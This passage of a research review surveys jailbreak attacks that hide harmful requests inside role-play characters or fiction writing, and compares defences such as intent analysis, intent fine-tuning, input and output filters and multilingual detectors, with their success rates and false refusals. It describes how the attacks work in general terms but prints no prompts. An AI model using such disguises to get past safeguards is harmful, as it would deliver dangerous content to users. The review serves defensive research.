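JailMeter, the researchers' own method, divides an answer into pieces and extracts the ones relevant to the original question. It repeats this until the extract stops improving, then judges the extract. Tests with parts of the method removed suggest that the padding itself causes errors. The final judge had a precision of 71% when it read the whole answer and 77% after one round of extraction.

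The noise in this study takes many forms, including code and long preambles, so the results are not specific to stories. Still, a W-CIA answer surrounds any instructions with characters and plot, and a judge has to decide whether those instructions answer the original request. Jiang and colleagues do not print the judging prompt they gave ChatGPT, so it is unclear whether ChatGPT compared each chapter with the original request or mainly checked whether the chapter was harmful.

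The wording of a judge's instructions can matter as much as the model. Huang and colleagues found that more capable models judged better than GPT-3.5-Turbo with most sets of instructions. But GPT-3.5-Turbo did better than GPT-4o mini with JailbreakRadar's instructions, and GPT-5.1 did worst with StrongREJECT's. So the 2023 judge's age alone is not a good reason to dismiss its verdicts.

The JailMeter researchers measured the 11 attacks again on 12 Llama and GPT models and saw "substantial ASR drops" for some methods compared with the original reports. These were typically methods that restate a request, break it up or optimise it repeatedly. The meaning drifts in the process, so the model answers a question that is no longer the harmful one. W-CIA was not among the attacks, but it also restates the request, and does so again on every attempt. A similar drop would not be surprising, though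 these results don't show how large it would be.

### The missing replication

No one appears to have published an independent rerun of T-CIA or W-CIA under the 2023 conditions. The *S-Eval* benchmark includes compositional instruction attacks, but it is a separate test with its own prompts, so it does not check the original figures.

It may no longer be possible to repeat the tests exactly on GPT-4 and ChatGPT, because companies often update or withdraw hosted models without notice. *A Coin Flip for Safety* gives this as one reason for testing only open models. ChatGLM2-6B, the only open model of the three, is still suitable. A useful rerun would give the original requests as many attempts as the disguised ones, keep every answer, and report success after one attempt as well as after five or ten. It would also use one judge to decide when to stop the search and another for the final score,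 and have people label a sample of both accepted and rejected answers.

Related attacks provide evidence that the general approach still works. *Intent-Hiding Jailbreaks* found that composed requests made small open models more likely to comply, and that the training a model received after pretraining seemed to matter more than its size.

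## Which defences were proposed and how similar ones perform

Jiang and colleagues suggested four defences against compositional attacks but tested none of them:

- Block prompts whose assigned character resembles the characters in successful attacks.
- Reconsider how much randomness a model uses when it chooses words.
- Train models on composed requests that T-CIA and W-CIA generate automatically.
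- Improve intent recognition.

Other researchers have since tested versions of the last two defences, and filters separate from the model. They tested these mostly against related attacks such as DAN and DeepInception, so the results apply to T-CIA and W-CIA only by analogy.

### Filtering characters and reducing randomness

The proposal for a character filter is based on a two-dimensional map where characters from successful T-CIA attacks clustered together. A program could compare the character in a new prompt with known harmful ones and block close matches. This would work only if the attack characters also differed from characters in harmless prompts, which the map doesn't include. A bully or swindler in a novelist's prompt could fall inside the cluster. The mapping method, UMAP, also preserves which points are neighbours better than it preserves distances, so a tight cluster is weak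 evidence for a filter that relies on distance.

An attacker could get around the filter with a description that lies outside the blocked region. The filter would also do nothing against W-CIA, which does not give the model an unpleasant character to play.

Randomness is a concern because repeated attempts raised success rates. With the temperature at zero, a model should give nearly the same answer each time it receives the same prompt, but that answer may be harmful, and an attacker can change the prompt. In *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria, 2025), models always chose the likeliest next token, yet DeepInception, the nested-story attack, still succeeded on 86% of harmful requests to GPT-4.1 mini. Removing randomness would also make harmless stories more repetitive.

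### Stating the purpose before answering

In *Intention Analysis Makes LLMs A Good Jailbreak Defender*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2024) tested a form of intent recognition that needs no further training. Let P be the user's prompt and M the model. An added instruction A asks the model to identify the essential purpose of P, with attention to safety, ethics and the law. The model's reply is

r = M(A, P).

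A second instruction, B, then asks for a final answer that takes this purpose into account and follows safety policy:

answer = M(A, P, r, B).

The researchers tested the defence against five attacks, including DAN and DeepInception, on eight models. The average attack success rate fell from 72.7% to 3.8% on the five most vulnerable models and from 13.8% to 0.1% on the other three. One of the vulnerable models was ChatGLM-6B, the predecessor of the open model that Jiang and colleagues attacked. On ChatGLM-6B, DAN's success rate fell from 29.0% to 5.5%, and DeepInception's fell from 100% to zero.

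For every attack in this comparison except DAN, the researchers counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no refusal phrase. This probably inflated the success rates measured without the defence. The low rates measured with the defence are more informative, because they mean the models almost always refused explicitly.

The extra step increased GPT-3.5's average response time from 6.1 to 8.3 seconds. It also made some models less helpful. On AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers to ordinary requests with a reference model's answers, Llama3-8B's win rate fell from 78.8% to 69.6% and DeepSeek-67B's from 86.4% to 78.6%. The other six models' win rates changed by less than four points, and two improved.

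The experiments also suggest that models can recognise the harmful intent in disguised requests when asked to look for it, but otherwise usually answer them. When asked for the purpose of prompts from SAP200, another set of disguised requests, most models identified it more than 90% of the time. Without the defence, the five vulnerable models gave safe answers to only about 30% of these prompts.

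Models that identified nearly every purpose still gave some harmful final answers, from 0.3% for Vicuna-7B to 19.3% for MPT-30B. The defence worked less well when the researchers replaced the stated purposes with a placeholder or random tokens, but DAN's success rate stayed below 10% even when every purpose was wrong.

Much of the protection must therefore come from the added instructions and the two-step format. On Vicuna-13B, a safety reminder alone left DAN's success rate at 52.5%, compared with 0.9% for Intention Analysis.

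### Training a model to infer intent

Yeo and colleagues found that Intention Analysis often failed against attackers who adapt their prompts over many attempts. Their alternative, Intent-FT, trains the model to state the purpose of every request before answering.

The researchers started with 100 disguised harmful requests, each paired with its plain version. They gave both versions to a larger model, DeepSeek-V3, which explained how to infer the plain request from the disguised one and then wrote a safe answer. They trained the target model to produce the explanation and the answer from the disguised request alone. To keep it useful, they added five times as many harmless requests, or ten times as many for GPT-4.1 mini, and had the model state a purpose for those too.

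The table gives attack success rates on 100 harmful requests. GPT-4.1 scored each answer from 1 to 10 for harmfulness, and only a score of 10 counted as a success. The adaptive attack optimises a prompt over up to 200 steps.

| Target model | Attack | No defence | Intention Analysis | Intent-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | DeepInception | 49% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PAIR | 88% | 32% | 19% |
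| Llama-3.1-8B | Adaptive attack | 90% | 17% | 7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | DeepInception | 63% | 0% | 6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | PAIR | 99% | 89% | 22% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Adaptive attack | 99% | 92% | 49% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | DeepInception | 86% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | PAIR | 98% | 60% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Adaptive attack | 63% | 48% | 0% |

Both defences stopped nearly all DeepInception attacks, but they may work less well against W-CIA. DeepInception uses a handmade template, whereas W-CIA, like PAIR, generates a new prompt for each attempt.

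The same study provides evidence on Jiang and colleagues' proposal to train on composed requests. When the researchers trained the models to refuse plain harmful requests, PAIR still succeeded on 96% to 100% of requests. With Intent-FT, about 60 disguised examples were enough to make Llama fairly robust. This supports the need for disguised examples, but Intent-FT also teaches the model to state the request's purpose, so the comparison does not show how much the examples would achieve alone.

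The researchers also gave the untrained models purposes written by the trained ones. This stopped nearly all the PAIR prompts that had worked on GPT-4.1 mini, but helped Qwen much less. The researchers attribute the difference to Qwen's weaker safety training. As with Intention Analysis, spelling out the purpose helps most when a model already tends to refuse harmful requests.

Intent-FT refused fewer harmless requests than the original Llama and GPT-4.1 mini did on XSTest, whose 250 harmless questions include one about how to "smash" an exam. The researchers had left the labels "safe" and "harmful" out of the stated purposes because a wrong label could cause a needless refusal.

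### When a request resembles an ordinary question

Intent is harder to recognise when an attacker rewords a harmful request as a general-knowledge question. In *Friend or Foe*, Ding, Kuang and colleagues (2025) tested several defences against such an attack. Intention Analysis reduced the attack's success rate from 78% to 6% on DeepSeek-R1 and from 72% to 26% on GPT-4.1, but only from 86% to 64% on Qwen-2.5. Paraphrasing the prompt before giving it to the model raised the attack's success rate on GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1.

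The researchers then wrote two protective system prompts, which are instructions the model receives before the user's message. In one, they told the model to analyse the user's intent regardless of phrasing, and in the other, to consider whether its answer could enable harm. They also fine-tuned Qwen-2.5 on 500 harmful and 500 benign examples, each with a written analysis of its intent.

| Defence | Qwen-2.5 ASR | GPT-4.1 ASR | DeepSeek-R1 ASR | Qwen-2.5 refusals on XSTest |
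|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 72% | 78% | 4% |
| Prompt about intent | 55% | 16% | 12% | 16% |
| Prompt about the answer's harm | 40% | 50% | 44% | 8% |
| Fine-tuning | 25% | Not tested | Not tested | 25% |

Fine-tuning gave Qwen the most protection, but it also made the model refuse a quarter of the harmless XSTest questions. Intent-FT avoided this problem on two of its models, perhaps because it used proportionally more harmless examples and left out the safety labels. Neither study tested this explanation, and the two studies trained their models against different attacks.

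Better training can't remove all uncertainty about a user's purpose, because a curious reader and an attacker may send exactly the same words. When the purpose isn't clear from the prompt, the defender has to decide which information is acceptable to give to either.

### A multilingual detector

All three *Prompt Packer* authors later worked on MLJailDe, a separate program that reads prompts before they reach the chatbot. In *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe training MLJailDe's small language model to place jailbreaks from different languages close together in its internal representation and harmless prompts further away. Unlike the character map, this method compares attacks with harmless text.

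The researchers began with 300 benign prompts and 300 jailbreaks in English and set aside 60 of the 600 for testing. They translated the rest into ten other languages, keeping only jailbreak translations that still drew harmful answers. The test set was the 60 reserved prompts in all 11 languages, or 660 items.

MLJailDe's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged 97.3% over five runs, with a best of 98.5%. GPT-5 scored 95.5% when asked whether each prompt was safe. When the researchers left one language out of MLJailDe's training and tested on it, the average score was 97.1%, with a low of 87.7% for Burmese.

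These scores mainly show that the detector can recognise similar attacks across languages, since the 660 items are versions of only 60 prompts. Handling an unfamiliar language is different from recognising an unfamiliar disguise. The paper breaks its results down by language, so they don't show how well MLJailDe would detect T-CIA or W-CIA. The detector also doesn't check the chatbot's answer.

### Checking the answer

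Checking the answer gives a defender another chance to catch an attack, because a successful attack has to produce harmful content. A W-CIA prompt can resemble an ordinary writing assignment, but an output filter can look for usable instructions in the resulting chapter. The HARC experiments offer some support for this approach, since the models' internal harm signals often reappeared while they were writing. But output filters have to make much the same judgements as judge models, and stories can mislead both.

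Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, compared input and output filters. They first tested 19 attacks on undefended models, then used five of the most effective to evaluate defences on Vicuna and GPT-3.5. A pair of input filters reduced attack success by an average of 82.3%, and a pair of output filters by 83.7%. Using all four reduced it by 94.6%. The reduction would be about 97% if the two pairs missed attacks independently, so attacks that get past one pair are probably somewhat more likely to get past the other.

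The four filters lowered AlpacaEval scores by an average of 7.8% and added about half a second to each response. Adding a safety reminder and a third output filter raised the reduction to 97.4%, but the delay grew to more than two seconds.

On two newer models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the four filters cut attack success by 92.3% and 96.1%. They also blocked 8.0% and 7.2% of XSTest questions, none of which the models had refused without filters. A different pair of input filters, with no output check, cut attack success by 90.4% and 84.8% and blocked only 1.2% of the questions.

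Checking the output added protection but also noticeably increased false refusals. Output checking may help more against compositional attacks than these averages suggest. Only one of the five attacks, ReNeLLM, closely resembles them, because it rewrites a request and nests it in another task. Some of the others add unusual text that an input filter might recognise. Luo and Han also did not design the attacks to evade the filters, whereas a determined attacker would.

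### How newer models respond to role-play and persuasion

Fixed role-play prompts are now much less effective. In Luo and Han's initial tests, DAN and two similar prompts succeeded on 0% to 1% of requests to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, even with five attempts per request. Without these prompts, the requests succeeded 7% of the time on GPT-4o and 5% on Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers suggest that safety training now covers familiar personas. If so, a well-known persona may itself trigger a refusal.

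ReNeLLM, which writes new disguises, still succeeded on 87% of requests to GPT-4o and 12% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, with a budget of 80 queries per request. With the same budget, plain requests succeeded on 11% for GPT-4o and 9% for Claude Sonnet 4. Resistance to a familiar persona is therefore little evidence of resistance to T-CIA, which generates a character for each request.

Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested newer Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models judged the answer harmful. The persuasion attack rewords a request once, using strategies like appeals to authority, role-play and hypothetical situations. Tree search tries many rewordings and develops the promising ones. The fixed templates include DAN-style role-play, encodings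 and other disguises.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six fixed templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |
| One persuasive rewording | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

The study does not report role-play separately, but its counts imply that fixed-template role-play succeeded at most about 1.0% of the time on Opus 4.8 and 0.2% on Fable 5. These limits assume that every successful template attack used role-play. The counts give no such limit for the persuasion attack, because it mixes role-play with other strategies.

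A single persuasive rewording worked far more often on Fable 5.1 than on the older Fable 5. Franco used a different attacker model for Fable 5.1, which could explain some of the gap. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that each new model will resist disguised requests better than the last.

These rates may also reflect safeguards beyond the models' own refusals. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), for example, describes safeguards in Fable 5.1 that prevent certain tasks in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity.

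### The cost to fiction and role-play

Of these defences, the character filter is the most likely to hinder novelists and role-playing gamers, because a villain in the prompt could trigger it. An output filter can instead check whether a passage gives readers something they could use outside the story. One of Ding and colleagues' system prompts uses a similar rule, permitting general information but not actionable details. It caused fewer false refusals than their other defences but still let through 40% to 50% of attacks.

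This rule suits W-CIA better than T-CIA, because in T-CIA the dialogue itself may be the harmful content. Whether a bigot's speech does harm depends on how the user uses it, and that may not be clear from the prompt or the answer.

XSTest only partly measures how much a defence hinders writers. Some of its questions involve fiction, and those wrongly refused in the CASCADE tests included questions about fictional characters' credit card details. But a short question is very different from a long scene with a violent character, so a low refusal rate on XSTest doesn't show that a novelist's requests would rarely be refused.

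Some role-play calls for the model to step out of the story. In May 2026, Telos, which evaluates AI models, tested 12 leading models on a harmful role-play in which the user begins to show signs of real distress. According to *The Oldest Failure Mode in Chatbot Safety Still Isn't Fixed*, only one of five providers had flagship models that handled it consistently. The test used a single scenario with ten runs per model, so it is a weak basis for ranking providers. But it illustrates a danger in treating everything inside a fictional frame as harmless, since the user may need help.
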